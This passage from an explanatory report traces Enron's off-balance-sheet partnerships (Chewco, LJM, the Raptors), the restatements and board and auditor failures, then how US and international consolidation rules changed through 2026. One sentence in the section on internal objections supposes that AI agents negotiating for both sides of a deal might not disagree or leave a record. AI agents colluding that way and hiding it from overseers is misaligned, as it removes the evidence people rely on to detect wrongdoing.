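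Chewco first paid for the interest entirely with bank loans that Enron guaranteed. Enron's staff knew that this did not meet the rule and looked for outside investors, but found none. In December they and Kopper arranged new financing. Barclays Bank lent Chewco $240 million, again with Enron's guarantee. JEDI, the partnership Chewco was joining, lent it another $132 million, about a third of the price of the interest. The remaining $11.5 million, almost exactly 3 percent of the total, was treated as equity.

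Kopper provided only about $125,000 of it. The other $11.4 million also came from Barclays, through two shell companies, under documents that called the interest "yield". The wording allowed the bank to treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say this practice was not unusual at the time.

Barclays also wanted security, so on December 30, 1997, JEDI sent the bank $6.6 million from the sale of one of its own investments to hold in reserve against the $11.4 million. This left at most $4.9 million of the equity at risk, about 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital. Chewco therefore failed the test from the start, and so did JEDI, because it no longer had an independent partner.

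Enron would have had a much better case for keeping $711 million of debt off its books that year if it had raised another $6.6 million of genuine outside money. Powers and colleagues could not tell whether Enron's staff did not find the money because they and the company's auditor were careless or because Kopper and others put their own interests first. A real investor would have claimed much of the profit that later went to Kopper, which gives him a motive but does not prove that he acted on it.

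It was also unclear who controlled Chewco. Kopper accepted some limits on his powers as its manager and transferred his ownership of both shell companies to William Dodson, whom colleagues later knew as his domestic partner. Even if Kopper still had control, he may have been too junior for his decisions to count as Enron's. A company can therefore fail to meet a test for controlling an entity even when its own employee runs it.

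Running Chewco took little work, and an Enron employee did most of it on Enron's time. Kopper's company still collected $1.6 million in management fees. In 1998 Enron paid Chewco another $400,000, which documents call a "restructuring", "amendment" or "nuisance" fee, and nobody could explain what it was for. When Enron decided to buy Chewco out, its treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, proposed giving the investors a return of $1 million. By McMahon's account, Fastow came back with a figure of $10 million. Kopper and Dodson eventually received about $10.5 million on their $125,000. In September 2001 Enron paid Chewco another $2.6 million for taxes, although Enron's own lawyer had told Fastow that Enron owed nothing.

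JEDI also allowed Enron to report gains on its own shares, which accounting rules generally forbid. JEDI held 12 million Enron shares, which it valued at market price, and Enron reported part of their rise as income from its stake in JEDI. It recorded $126 million this way in the first quarter of 2000. When the shares fell a year later, Enron left out its part of the loss, about $90 million.

### The chief financial officer's partnerships

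In June 1999 Enron's board allowed Fastow, by then chief financial officer, to run a partnership, LJM1, that would do business with Enron. LJM1 raised $15 million from two investors linked to banks, and Fastow said he would add $1 million. LJM2 followed in October, with commitments of $394 million from about 50 investors. LJM2's offering document listed Fastow's access to Enron's information as one of the partnership's attractions.

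LJM1's first deal involved Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had paid $10 million for them, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron could not sell them before the end of the year, and every change in their price affected its reported earnings. The block was so large and hard to trade that a bank would have charged a prohibitive price for a put option, the right to sell the shares at a fixed price, if it had agreed to sell one at all. Enron instead transferred some of its own stock to LJM1, LJM1 put part of that stock into a new SPE, and the SPE gave Enron the option.

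The SPE started with $3.75 million in cash and Enron shares worth about $80 million. The option it had granted was worth about $104 million, so its liabilities exceeded its assets from the first day. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, nevertheless accepted that the SPE met the 3 percent rule. Andersen's staff may have counted the shares at their full market price, ignoring a four-year restriction on selling them.

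Early in 2000 Enron's analysts calculated a 68 percent chance that the SPE would default. Enron ended the arrangement that spring. It gave up options worth $207 million and about $27 million in cash, and received shares worth roughly $161 million after allowing for the restriction. By then Fastow, Kopper and several colleagues had acquired an interest in the SPE through another partnership. Within about two months, Fastow's family foundation received $4.5 million on an investment of $25,000, and two employees each received about $1 million on investments of $5,800. Powers and colleagues estimated that Fastow gained at least $30 million in total from the LJM partnerships.

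The LJM partnerships also bought assets that Enron wanted off its balance sheet before a reporting period ended. They bought interests in seven assets late in the third and fourth quarters of 1999, and Enron later bought five of them back. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

In one of these deals, LJM1 paid $11.3 million for 13 percent of a company building a power plant in Cuiabá, Brazil. The stake came with a board seat, and Enron maintained that it no longer controlled the company. It stopped consolidating the company and recorded $65 million of income on a contract to supply the plant with gas. LJM1 apparently never filled the seat. Two years later Enron bought the stake back for $14.4 million, although the plant had run into serious technical and environmental problems.

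Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had privately agreed to protect the partnerships from loss in three deals, but they also considered more innocent explanations plausible. If Enron did agree to this, the partnerships had nothing at risk and the deals were not real sales.

Large banks helped with other transactions of this kind. *Fishtail, Bacchus, Sundance, and Slapshot* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, traces one that began in December 2000. Enron put its paper-trading business into a joint venture at a value of $200 million, although it carried the main asset on its books at about $85 million. The other side had to contribute $50 million, but LJM2 paid $8 million in cash and Chase only promised the remaining $42 million. A shell company then borrowed $200 million from Citigroup to buy Enron's interest, and Enron guaranteed the price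 without disclosing the guarantee. Although the transaction was a loan to Enron, Enron recorded it as a sale and reported a profit of $112 million. It returned the money to Citigroup six months later through another joint venture.

### Why the Raptors moved no risk

The Raptors, four SPEs that Enron and LJM2 set up in 2000, had the largest effect on Enron's earnings. Enron owned stakes in other companies, including young technology firms, and reported changes in their value as income or loss each quarter. The stakes had risen sharply, and Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, wanted to protect the gains. But many were too large and too hard to sell for an outside firm to insure.

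LJM2 invested $30 million in the first Raptor. Enron contributed its own shares, and rights to receive more of them, with a market value of about $537 million. The Raptor then agreed to pay Enron for any fall in the value of certain investments, in exchange for receiving any gains.

Suppose one of those investments falls from 100 to 60. Enron records a loss of 40 on the investment and a gain of 40 on the Raptor's promise, so its profit does not change. But unlike an insurer, which would pay with its own money, the Raptor has little to pay with except the shares Enron put into it. Enron gets back its own shares, worth 40, and its shareholders bear the whole loss, which never appears in the company's earnings.

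If Enron's share price and the value of its investments fell together, the Raptor would be unable to pay at all. The third Raptor was even weaker. Enron funded it with shares in New Power, an electricity retailer it had created, and used it to hedge against a fall in the price of those same shares. Each fall increased what the Raptor owed and reduced its ability to pay.

LJM2 put in $30 million to satisfy the 3 percent rule, but the money was not at risk for long. Under an unwritten understanding, the first Raptor would not start protecting Enron's investments until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron paid the Raptor that amount for an option that would be valuable only if Enron's share price fell substantially. The Raptor passed the $41 million on to LJM2 as a return on its investment, so the original $30 million still counted as equity. Fastow later told LJM2's investors that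 they had already received their capital and a return on it. Two of the other Raptors received the same payment from Enron for similar options.

Once LJM2 had been paid, it had little reason to bargain. In mid-September 2000 Enron and the first Raptor agreed on a set of contracts and dated them August 3, when shares in Avici Systems, one of the protected investments, reached their highest price, $162.50. The shares had fallen to about $95 by mid-September, so the earlier date let Enron offset a loss of nearly $75 million that had already happened. A counterparty with its own money at stake would have refused that date. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why Enron chose it.

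Enron's share price and the value of its investments fell in the months that followed. By late March 2001 the first and third Raptors owed Enron $504 million more than they could pay, so Enron faced a loss of that size. It covered most of the gap by pledging the other two Raptors' spare assets and adding more than $800 million of contracts for its own shares, and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. Prices kept falling, and Enron closed the Raptors in September.

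| Quarter | Reported pre-tax earnings ($ million) | Without the Raptors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2000 | 364 | 295 | 69 |
| Fourth, 2000 | 286 | −176 | 462 |
| First, 2001 | 536 | 281 | 255 |
| Second, 2001 | 530 | 490 | 40 |
| Third, 2001 | −210 | −461 | 251 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 | 1,077 |

The Raptors kept almost $1 billion of investment losses out of Enron's earnings over the five quarters, and interest income accounts for the rest of the difference. The figures leave out the $710 million charge Enron took when it closed the Raptors.

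### What Enron restated

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced that charge, of $544 million after tax, and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Most of the reduction corrected a basic error. Enron had given the Raptors shares and share contracts in exchange for promissory notes worth $1 billion, and had counted the notes as an increase in its equity, though they were only promises to pay.

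Three weeks later Enron announced that it would restate its accounts from 1997 onwards to include Chewco, JEDI and the SPE from the Rhythms deal.

| Year | Net income first reported ($ million) | Reduction in net income | Reduction in equity | Increase in debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 258 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 391 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 710 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 754 | 628 |

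Over the four years, the restatement removed $508 million of net income, or 19 percent of the total. The Rhythms SPE accounted for $95 million of this reduction in 1999 and $8 million in 2000. The equity and debt figures are balances for each year, so adding them across years would count the same debt several times. All the additional debt came from Chewco and JEDI.

These corrections cover only a small part of what Enron kept off its books, and they leave out Citigroup's $200 million, for example. At a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing (*The Financial Collapse of Enron*, 2002), one congressman said Enron had about 4,000 partnerships, though he did not claim to be exact. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001.

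### The board, the auditor and the disclosures

The board knew that Fastow would be on both sides of the LJM deals. It relied mainly on a review of every transaction by Enron's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer, and on an annual review by the board's audit committee. The two officers took a narrow view of their job, and the committee's reviews reportedly lasted 10 to 15 minutes. In at least 13 deals with LJM2, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow, directly or indirectly.

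The directors also failed to find out what Fastow was earning. He told them in May 2000 that he spent about three hours a week on the partnerships and that LJM2 expected an annual return of about 18 percent. In October he gave LJM2's investors a figure of 51 percent. The board's finance committee asked for a review of his pay that month, but nobody asked him how much he was earning until newspapers wrote about the partnerships a year later.

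Investigators disagree about how much the directors understood. Powers and Troubh concluded that managers had withheld important information from the board, but that the board should have questioned what it did receive. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had subpoena power, and its staff interviewed 13 past and present directors. Its harsher report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), found that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting and billions of dollars of off-the-books activity.

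The evidence on the first Raptor favours the senators. Notes apparently taken by the company secretary at the finance committee's meeting in May 2000 include "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." A list of the deal's risks began with "Accounting scrutiny." The directors have a better defence for the third Raptor and the rescue of March 2001, because apparently nobody brought either to the board.

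Arthur Andersen charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM deals, on top of its regular audit fees, and then audited the results. It also helped design the Raptors. In a December 2000 memorandum, its local team recorded that it had consulted two partners in Chicago before accepting an agreement under which the Raptors guaranteed one another's debts. The memorandum was amended in October 2001 to record that the partners had advised against the agreement. In February 2001 Andersen staff met to discuss serious concerns about LJM. Two of them met Enron's audit committee a week later, but there is no evidence that they raised those concerns.

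In the case of Chewco, Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm had not known about the $6.6 million in the reserve accounts. Andersen would not let its staff be interviewed, so Powers and colleagues could neither confirm nor disprove this.

Enron disclosed in its public filings that a senior officer ran the LJM partnerships, but not how much he made or what the deals were for. It also claimed, apparently without any basis, that the terms were reasonable compared with those it could get from outsiders. The chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce quoted an internal memo advising staff to be "as innocuous as possible" when describing such deals. Rules on related parties depend on the company to identify the relationship and describe it honestly, but Fastow's own group, which had the most to hide, had a large part in drafting the disclosures.

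### Who objected, and what exposed the deals

Several employees objected long before the collapse. In 1997 Fastow told the man negotiating with Chewco for Enron that he was pushing too hard. Vincent Kaminski, who led Enron's research group, says he advised against the Rhythms deal because of Fastow's conflict of interest and the SPE's dependence on Enron's shares. His superior did not recall the conversation. In September 2000 Stuart Zisman, a lawyer at Enron, warned in a memo that most of the investments going into the Raptors were bad and that people might think Enron was "cooking" its books. Senior colleagues thought he was wrong about the investments and did nothing more.

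McMahon, the treasurer, went to Skilling in March 2000. According to McMahon's notes, he was negotiating against his own boss and felt pressure to accept deals that were bad for Enron, and resisting those deals affected people's bonuses. Skilling remembered only a conversation about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job in the company, and the Raptors, LJM2's most profitable deals, followed.

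The best-known warning came in August 2001, when Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, wrote to Lay that she feared the company would collapse in a series of accounting scandals. Her letter appears in an appendix to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' report on the board. Lay asked Vinson & Elkins, the law firm that had prepared documents for Chewco and the Raptors, to look into her concerns. The firm did not recommend a wider investigation.

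The deals continued despite these warnings until falling share prices left the Raptors unable to pay and forced Enron to announce a large loss. Reporters then looked into Fastow's partnerships, and in late October 2001 the board asked for a briefing on Chewco. Employees and lawyers searched Enron's files and found documents from December 1997 that showed how JEDI had funded the reserve accounts. They took the documents to Andersen, which agreed that Enron should have consolidated Chewco all along. Kopper pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering in 2002, and Fastow pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004.

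McMahon's notes, Zisman's memo and Kaminski's recollections still helped investigators show what people inside the company had known and when. This evidence of internal objections exists because Enron's business units had their own results to protect and employed people to bargain for them. AI agents negotiating for both sides might not disagree in the same way, or leave a record if they did.

### How well Enron fits the case of surplus

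Enron had no surplus in Jensen's sense, because it was short of cash and wanted to keep investing. Under a rule that required it to pay out spare cash, it would have paid nothing. A rule based on reported profit would have done harm. The Raptors added $1,077 million to pre-tax earnings, so at a payout rate of 60 percent Enron would have had to pay shareholders another $646 million, using borrowed money or cash from its operations.

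The payments to insiders are a closer match. Enron paid cash to entities that its managers ran and often received little or nothing in return, as in the earlier example of the fee of 50. Some of these payments were fees, but others were the price of an option, a contribution to taxes or the cost of buying back an asset, so a payout rule covering only inflated service fees would have missed most of the money. Fastow and Kopper kept their gains, which makes this tunnelling. Managers who wanted a reserve for the company's future projects could have used the same kinds of payment and left the cash in the entity.

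The 3 percent rule would also have been a weak defence against such a reserve. If a friendly investor put $3 into an SPE for every $97 from the firm, the SPE would have had the required proportion of outside equity without borrowing anything. Chewco failed the test because Barclays demanded security for its loan. A reserve with no lender would have avoided that problem and left no collateral agreement in the files. An accountant might still have objected that money in a bank account is not really at risk, or that the firm kept control.

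## How the consolidation tests were rewritten after 2001

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, began reviewing the treatment of special-purpose entities in 2001, the year Enron collapsed. It issued FASB Interpretation No. 46, or FIN 46, in January 2003 and a revised version, FIN 46(R), that December. By then several large banks had restructured the entities they sponsored to avoid the new rules. FASB changed the main test again in 2009, after a financial crisis in which banks paid for losses in entities they had kept off their balance sheets.

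### The test of expected losses

Under FIN 46, an accountant first decides whether an entity's voting shares reliably show who controls it. If they do not, the entity is a variable interest entity (VIE). An entity is a VIE if it has too little equity at risk to finance its activities without further support from someone who would share its losses. It is also a VIE if its equity holders as a group cannot direct its main activities, are protected from its losses, or cannot receive the profits left over.

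FIN 46 raised the old 3 percent threshold to 10 percent. Accountants had to presume that equity below 10 percent of an entity's assets was too little, unless the company could show otherwise. Even when equity exceeded 10 percent, the auditor still had to assess whether it was enough, according to IAS Plus' *FASB adopts new VIE (ex-SPE) consolidation rules*.

The rule, reproduced in FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009), also excludes equity funded with money that the investor borrowed or received from the entity or from anyone else involved in it. Nearly all of Chewco's equity would probably have failed this condition because it came from Barclays, Chewco's main lender. LJM2's investment in the first Raptor would also have been doubtful, since the Raptor soon paid LJM2 more than LJM2 had invested.

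A VIE's primary beneficiary has to consolidate it. FIN 46 defined this as whoever would absorb most of the entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected residual returns, which are roughly its gains above the average outcome. If these were different parties, the one absorbing most of the losses had to consolidate. If nobody had a majority of either, nobody consolidated, as projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing* explains.

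These rules would have required the firm to consolidate a simple version of the cash reserve described earlier, because its 3 percent of outside equity is below the new threshold and the firm would absorb most of any loss. But a reserve of government bonds has very small expected losses, so the firm could pay an outside party a small fee to take on most of them. The outside party would then have to consolidate the reserve, even if the firm kept the right to nearly all the returns.

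The test could also make firms consolidate too much. Because FASB counted a manager's fees among an entity's returns, firms that only managed investments could become primary beneficiaries. According to Asset Securitization Report's *FASB no relief in sight for CDO managers*, the fund manager Federated Investors thought it might have to consolidate $1.1 billion of assets, although the most it could lose on them was less than $1 million.

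### A small note and a large balance sheet

Suppose an entity has assets of 1,000. It has a 78 percent chance of losing nothing, a 21 percent chance of losing 5 and a 1 percent chance of losing 95. Its expected loss is 0.21 × 5 + 0.01 × 95, or 2. The sponsoring bank sells an outsider a note of 5, which absorbs the first 5 of any loss, and promises to cover the rest.

| Loss on the assets | Probability | Outsider's loss | Sponsor's loss |
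|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 21% | 5 | 0 |
| 95 | 1% | 5 | 90 |
| Expected loss: 2.0 | | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The outsider absorbs 1.1 of the expected loss of 2, which is a majority, so it must report all 1,000 of the assets as its own, even though it can never lose more than 5. The sponsor reports none of them, although it would bear 90 of the 95 lost in the worst case. The actual calculation under FIN 46 was longer because it measured losses against the average outcome instead of against zero, but it still allowed a sponsor to avoid reporting the assets while bearing most of the worst-case loss.

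Bankers called these instruments expected-loss notes. The notes needed buyers willing to report a very large balance sheet, and GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* describes a plan to sell them to hedge funds. Hedge funds could accept the extra assets more easily than banks could, because bank regulators require capital against them.

### The banks' conduits

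The main users of the notes were banks that sponsored asset-backed commercial paper conduits. A conduit is an SPE that buys loans, customer debts and securities and pays for them by selling commercial paper, which is debt due within weeks or months. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, describe conduits that typically held assets maturing in three to five years and funded them with paper of 30 days or less. Whenever paper matured, the conduit had to sell more to repay it. Money market funds bought the paper because the sponsoring bank almost always promised to provide the money if the conduit could not pay.

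CFO, a magazine for finance executives, put conduit assets in 2003 at about $20 billion for JP Morgan Chase, $39.5 billion for Bank One and $55 billion for Citigroup. The banks expected to need $8 million of capital for every $100 million of assets they consolidated. A note covering expected losses was much cheaper. In CFO's illustration, expected losses on $100 million of assets are 0.2 percent, or $200,000, and the noteholder earns 25 percent a year on that amount, so the note adds $50,000 a year to the cost of financing.

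Mellon Financial first had to calculate its conduit's expected loss, which determined how large a note it needed to sell. The conduit had $1.2 billion of assets and had never come close to a loss in 12 years. Its manager, Jonathan Widich, told CFO magazine that the expected loss was therefore zero, but he knew the accountants would not accept that. Mellon's own staff built a model that assumed every asset a rating agency downgraded would default. They ran thousands of simulations and arrived at a figure below 0.1 percent of assets, which satisfied Mellon's auditors.

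Some banks considered merging their conduits instead. If three or more sponsors shared the losses, none would bear a majority, so none would consolidate the merged conduit. But each bank would take on the risk of its competitors' customers, so most chose notes. By the autumn of 2003, HSBC, Citigroup, Mellon, Fleet and Royal Bank of Canada had used notes to restructure at least some of their conduits.

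Acharya and colleagues report that Citigroup restructured $93 billion of conduits and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. The $93 billion is hard to reconcile with CFO's $55 billion, but by either figure almost all the assets stayed off the balance sheet. In 2004, Bank of America had $45.4 billion in unconsolidated conduits and $7.7 billion in consolidated ones. An industry group later estimated that the notes amounted to only about 0.1 percent of total conduit assets.

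Citigroup's Eureka conduit soon tested whether noteholders would really take the first losses. Eureka held $200 million of debts owed by customers of the Italian food company Parmalat when news of a fraud there broke. Citigroup bought the debts from Eureka as soon as their soundness came into question. Sponsors had often done this to protect the buyers of commercial paper, but it might also protect the noteholder. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Market leader Citigroup to set expected loss precedent*, Ronald Lott, who wrote FIN 46, was concerned that off-balance-sheet treatment might be wrong if a sponsor took losses before the noteholder.

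It was unclear whether Eureka's noteholder would lose anything. But one commercial paper investor told the publication that banks sold the notes intending that "they're not ever going to draw on them." The notes paid about 20 percent a year, and if the investor was right, much of that yield was a fee for using someone else's balance sheet.

### One conduit under two sets of rules

FASB decided which assets appeared on a bank's balance sheet, but bank regulators decided how much capital the bank needed. They distinguished between two kinds of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the sponsor had to repay the conduit's commercial paper whatever happened to the conduit's assets, so regulators required as much capital as for assets on the balance sheet. Under a liquidity guarantee, the sponsor did not have to pay if the assets were in default, and American regulators required no capital for it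 until 2004.

The difference was small in practice, because banks defined "default" so that the paper would almost always mature before a default occurred. Investors who saw the assets deteriorating could wait a few weeks, be repaid and leave the sponsor with the loss.

In July 2004 the federal regulators of banks and savings institutions permanently allowed sponsors to exclude consolidated conduit assets from the total used to calculate their risk-based capital requirement (OCC, Federal Reserve Board, FDIC and OTS, 2004). Sponsors instead had to hold a tenth of the usual capital against their liquidity guarantees. Sponsors still had a reason to sell expected-loss notes, because a second capital requirement was based on all the assets on a bank's balance sheet.

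European banks had to consolidate their conduits when they adopted International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules that most countries outside the United States use. But most European regulators still treated the conduits as off-balance-sheet when they calculated capital requirements, and the banks kept sponsoring them. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for any others, and Acharya and colleagues found that banks there sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but this suggests that banks cared more about the capital requirement than about whether the assets appeared on their balance sheets.

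American banks' behaviour fits this too. Those with less equity for their size sponsored more conduits with liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found no such relationship for credit guarantees, which exposed banks to almost the same losses but saved no capital. If banks had wanted conduits only as investments, the type of guarantee should not have mattered.

FIN 46 did reduce off-balance-sheet activity somewhat. In *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*, Bens and Monahan (2008) found that the volume of asset-backed commercial paper began to fall when FASB first proposed the rule, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. They also found that those banks undertook costly restructurings to avoid consolidation.

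After this reduction, the market grew again, from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, with growth picking up late in 2004. By then the banks had finished restructuring and the regulators had confirmed the capital exemption, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed. FIN 46 appears to have interrupted the growth of conduits and made them more expensive to run, but it probably did little to reduce the risk sponsors carried.

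### The assets return, 2007–2008

On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, because it could no longer value them. Investors in commercial paper began to doubt what the conduits owned. Within a day, the interest that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other. Many investors refused to buy new paper, and by December the market had shrunk to $833 billion.

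The sponsors had to honour their guarantees. Acharya and colleagues checked what happened to every conduit that a major rating agency downgraded or stopped rating. Only 2.5 percent of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors with liquidity guarantees were repaid in full. The researchers counted a conduit as defaulting whenever they could not confirm that it had repaid investors, so the true proportion may be lower.

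Most of the losses therefore stayed with the banks. Acharya and colleagues estimated them at $68 billion to $204 billion, but they assumed that the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. Share prices are firmer evidence. Over three days around August 9, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell by about 1.1 percentage points more than shares in a comparable bank with no conduits.

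Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) were a variant with weaker guarantees. Besides commercial paper, an SIV sold longer-term notes that the sponsor did not insure and junior notes that absorbed the first losses. Citigroup ran seven SIVs and initially insisted that it would not consolidate them, according to Accountancy Age's *Citi brings $49bn SIVs on balance sheet*. In December 2007 it decided to consolidate them after two rating agencies warned that they might downgrade the SIVs' debt. HSBC and the German bank WestLB had already rescued theirs, according to the New York Sun's *Citigroup To Bail Out Its Seven SIVs*.

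Citigroup said that asset sales and other reductions had cut the SIVs' assets, excluding cash, from $87 billion in August to $49 billion. In a separate statement, Citigroup (2007) put their total assets on December 12 at $62 billion, including $13 billion of cash. The SIVs owed $48 billion on medium-term notes and $10 billion on commercial paper. The junior notes had a market value of $2.5 billion, about 4 percent of total assets, and Citigroup had now promised to support the rest.

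Citigroup had earlier committed to buy up to $10 billion of the SIVs' paper, but its new promise went further. Investors in credit card securitizations had apparently expected this kind of rescue, and a test that counts only contractual promises will miss it.

Citigroup also bought $25 billion of commercial paper that funded collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are SPEs that hold bonds and loans. It had promised to finance the CDOs if they could not sell their paper below a set interest rate. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Citi Details ABCP CDO Exposures*, Citigroup owned all the paper by the end of 2007 and consolidated the assets. It also had large interests in other CDOs, and told investors that falling values had exposed those interests to a significant share of the expected losses. It thought it might have to consolidate those CDOs if it bought more of their securities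 or if the contracts changed.

Those conditions came from a weakness in FIN 46(R). A company generally had to reconsider who the primary beneficiary was only after an event such as a new contract or a purchase of more interests. If falling asset prices alone moved most of the expected losses to the sponsor, the earlier conclusion could remain unchanged.

### From expected losses to power

FASB replaced the test in June 2009 with Statement No. 167, or FAS 167, which took effect in 2010. A company now has to consolidate a VIE if it has both

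- the power to direct the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance, and
- an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the VIE.

The second condition no longer requires a majority. In the earlier example, the sponsor presumably chooses the conduit's assets and manages its funding, and it could lose 90, so it must consolidate all 1,000 even if it sells the note of 5. The outsider has no power over the conduit, so it consolidates nothing. Companies may still calculate expected losses, but cannot rely on the calculation alone.

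FASB also tried to prevent companies from disguising their power over an entity. A company that holds this power has it even if it never uses it. If a company's share of the risks or benefits is much larger than its stated power, its accountants must consider whether it has more power than the documents suggest. They must also ignore contract terms that have no real effect and keep reassessing which company is the primary beneficiary.

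A right to dismiss the decision-maker matters only if one party can exercise it alone. If a hundred investors must vote together to remove a sponsor, the sponsor still has power under the test. This precaution is sensible when investors are scattered, because they rarely act together.

The new test suits a cash reserve better than the old one did. The most important decision about a reserve is presumably what to spend it on. If the reserve is a VIE, a firm that can make that decision and expects to benefit from the reserve must consolidate it, however small the expected losses are.

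FAS 167 gives companies a reason to divide or give up power. If two unrelated parties must both agree to every important decision, neither is the primary beneficiary, so nobody consolidates the entity. A company can also keep most of the economic risk and argue that someone else makes the decisions that matter most, as Meta has done with a data-centre venture. Accountants have to decide which activities matter most instead of estimating losses, and a company that helped design the entity has had a chance to influence the answer.

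Not-for-profit organizations are also exempt, unless a business uses one much like a VIE to get around the rules. An auditor may therefore have to judge what the organization is for.

A companion rule, Statement No. 166, also ended the exemption for "qualifying" SPEs, which FIN 46 had left in place. A qualifying SPE could do little more than hold financial assets and pass on the money they produced. The company that had transferred the assets did not have to consolidate it, even if that company kept all the equity. Many credit card and mortgage securitizations had used this exemption.

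Under the new rules, Citigroup added about $137 billion to its balance sheet on January 1, 2010, Bank of America about $100 billion and JPMorgan Chase about $88 billion. Credit card trusts accounted for a large part of each total, and the banks also consolidated conduits. The assets, about $325 billion in all, already existed, and in many cases the banks already managed them and stood to lose if borrowers did not repay.

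Bank regulators withdrew their 2004 exclusion at about the same time, with a transition period, so capital requirements began to follow the accounts more closely. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of FAS 167 on the amount of off-balance-sheet activity, as does the conduit market's loss of more than a third of its volume in the second half of 2007, well before the new test existed. The amounts that returned to the balance sheets show that FAS 167 covered entities its predecessor had missed, but they don't show how many new entities banks would have created without it.

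### The international version

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes IFRS, issued a similar test in 2011. Under IFRS 10, an investor controls an entity if and only if it has power over the entity, is exposed or has rights to variable returns from it, and can use its power to affect those returns. The third condition separates an owner from an agent. A fund manager may decide what a fund buys and earn a fee that rises with the fund's profits, but does not have to consolidate the fund if it mainly acts for other investors.

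A company can bear losses without having power. In a March 2010 paper, written while the board was still developing the standard, IASB staff considered a bank that would lose money if an SPE's assets fell in value. The bank has the right to buy the assets at a fair price if the SPE decides to sell. The staff treated this as a protective right. It lets the bank limit its losses after someone else has decided to sell, but gives it no say in that decision.

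IFRS 10 applies one definition of control to every kind of entity, whereas American accountants use the power test for VIEs and usually look for a majority of votes in other entities. The difference matters for business groups because, under IFRS 10, a shareholder with well under half the votes can have power if the other shareholders are numerous and scattered. The definition can therefore cover some of the 20 or 30 percent blocks that control companies in pyramids, though not the 3 percent cross-holdings of a Japanese-style group.

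### FASB's work since 2022

FASB kept the two-part test when it amended the VIE rules in 2015. The amendment, FASB (2015), confirms that the primary beneficiary can be a lender or guarantor that owns no shares. Accountants still have to choose between the VIE rules and the voting rules before applying either, and many find the choice difficult.

In 2021 FASB asked for comments on a plan to rearrange its consolidation guidance under a new heading, Topic 812. It dropped the plan in April 2022. CFO Dive reports that FASB's staff expected companies to spend money revising their past assessments without the subject becoming any less complex. James Kroeker, the vice chairman, said the board did not generally hear complaints about the outcomes, but nonspecialists found the language "impenetrable". The chairman, Richard Jones, started a research project on whether one model could replace the two.

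That research had not produced a new standard by October 2026. FASB's *Agenda Consultation* (2025) asked the public about the board's future priorities, and FASB spent the following year reviewing the responses. Deloitte's *FASB Releases IAC Meeting Recap* (2026) reports that FASB's committee of investors discussed the consolidation model in November 2025, along with the leasing of technology assets and circular transactions among AI companies.

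On January 28, 2026, FASB decided to do more research into gaps in the consolidation rules and added a project to define "common control", according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Accounting Board to Tackle Thorny ‘Common Control’ Definition* (2026). Two companies are under common control when the same person or parent controls both, even if neither controls the other. FASB's rules use the term without defining it. The new definition will draw on existing guidance and practice, according to Forvis Mazars' *Quarterly Financial Reporting Update Q1 2026* (2026), so it may not change many outcomes.

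In the earlier example of the 50 fee, a clearer definition could help an auditor recognize the affiliate if the same person controls both it and the firm. The definition alone would not put the affiliate's cash into the firm's accounts.

In April FASB began another research project, on emerging issues including investments in data infrastructure and non-traditional lending (Deloitte, *FASB Adds New Research Project to Its Agenda*, 2026). In July it discussed complaints that companies account differently for buying some VIEs than for buying other assets, even when the deals are economically similar. This was one of several concerns about the acquisition rules listed in Deloitte's *FASB Holds July 8 Meeting* (2026).

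Bramwell (2026), in *FASB Focuses on Equity Method Investments in Latest Proposal*, reports that FASB proposed targeted changes to the equity method in October. Companies use this method to report their stakes in entities they influence but do not control, as Enron did for JEDI. If a firm owns half of a venture that holds 100 in cash, the 100 does not appear in the firm's cash balance. A payout rule that limits how much cash a firm may hold would therefore not cover it.

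## Surplus that owners could see but not reach: foreign and unrestricted subsidiaries, 2004–2026

At the end of 2017, American multinationals held about $1 trillion of cash abroad, mostly in foreign subsidiaries that their consolidated accounts already included. They kept it abroad because bringing it home to pay shareholders would have triggered a tax. The consolidation tests that FASB rewrote after Enron did not affect this cash, because the firms had not hidden any entities.

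Dividend law and loan agreements can also leave out a subsidiary that appears in the consolidated accounts. The people who write payout rules decide which entities to count, separately from the accountants who decide which to consolidate.

### Which accounts dividend law uses

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, directors of a British company who want to pay a dividend must check it against that company's individual accounts, even if it also publishes consolidated ones.

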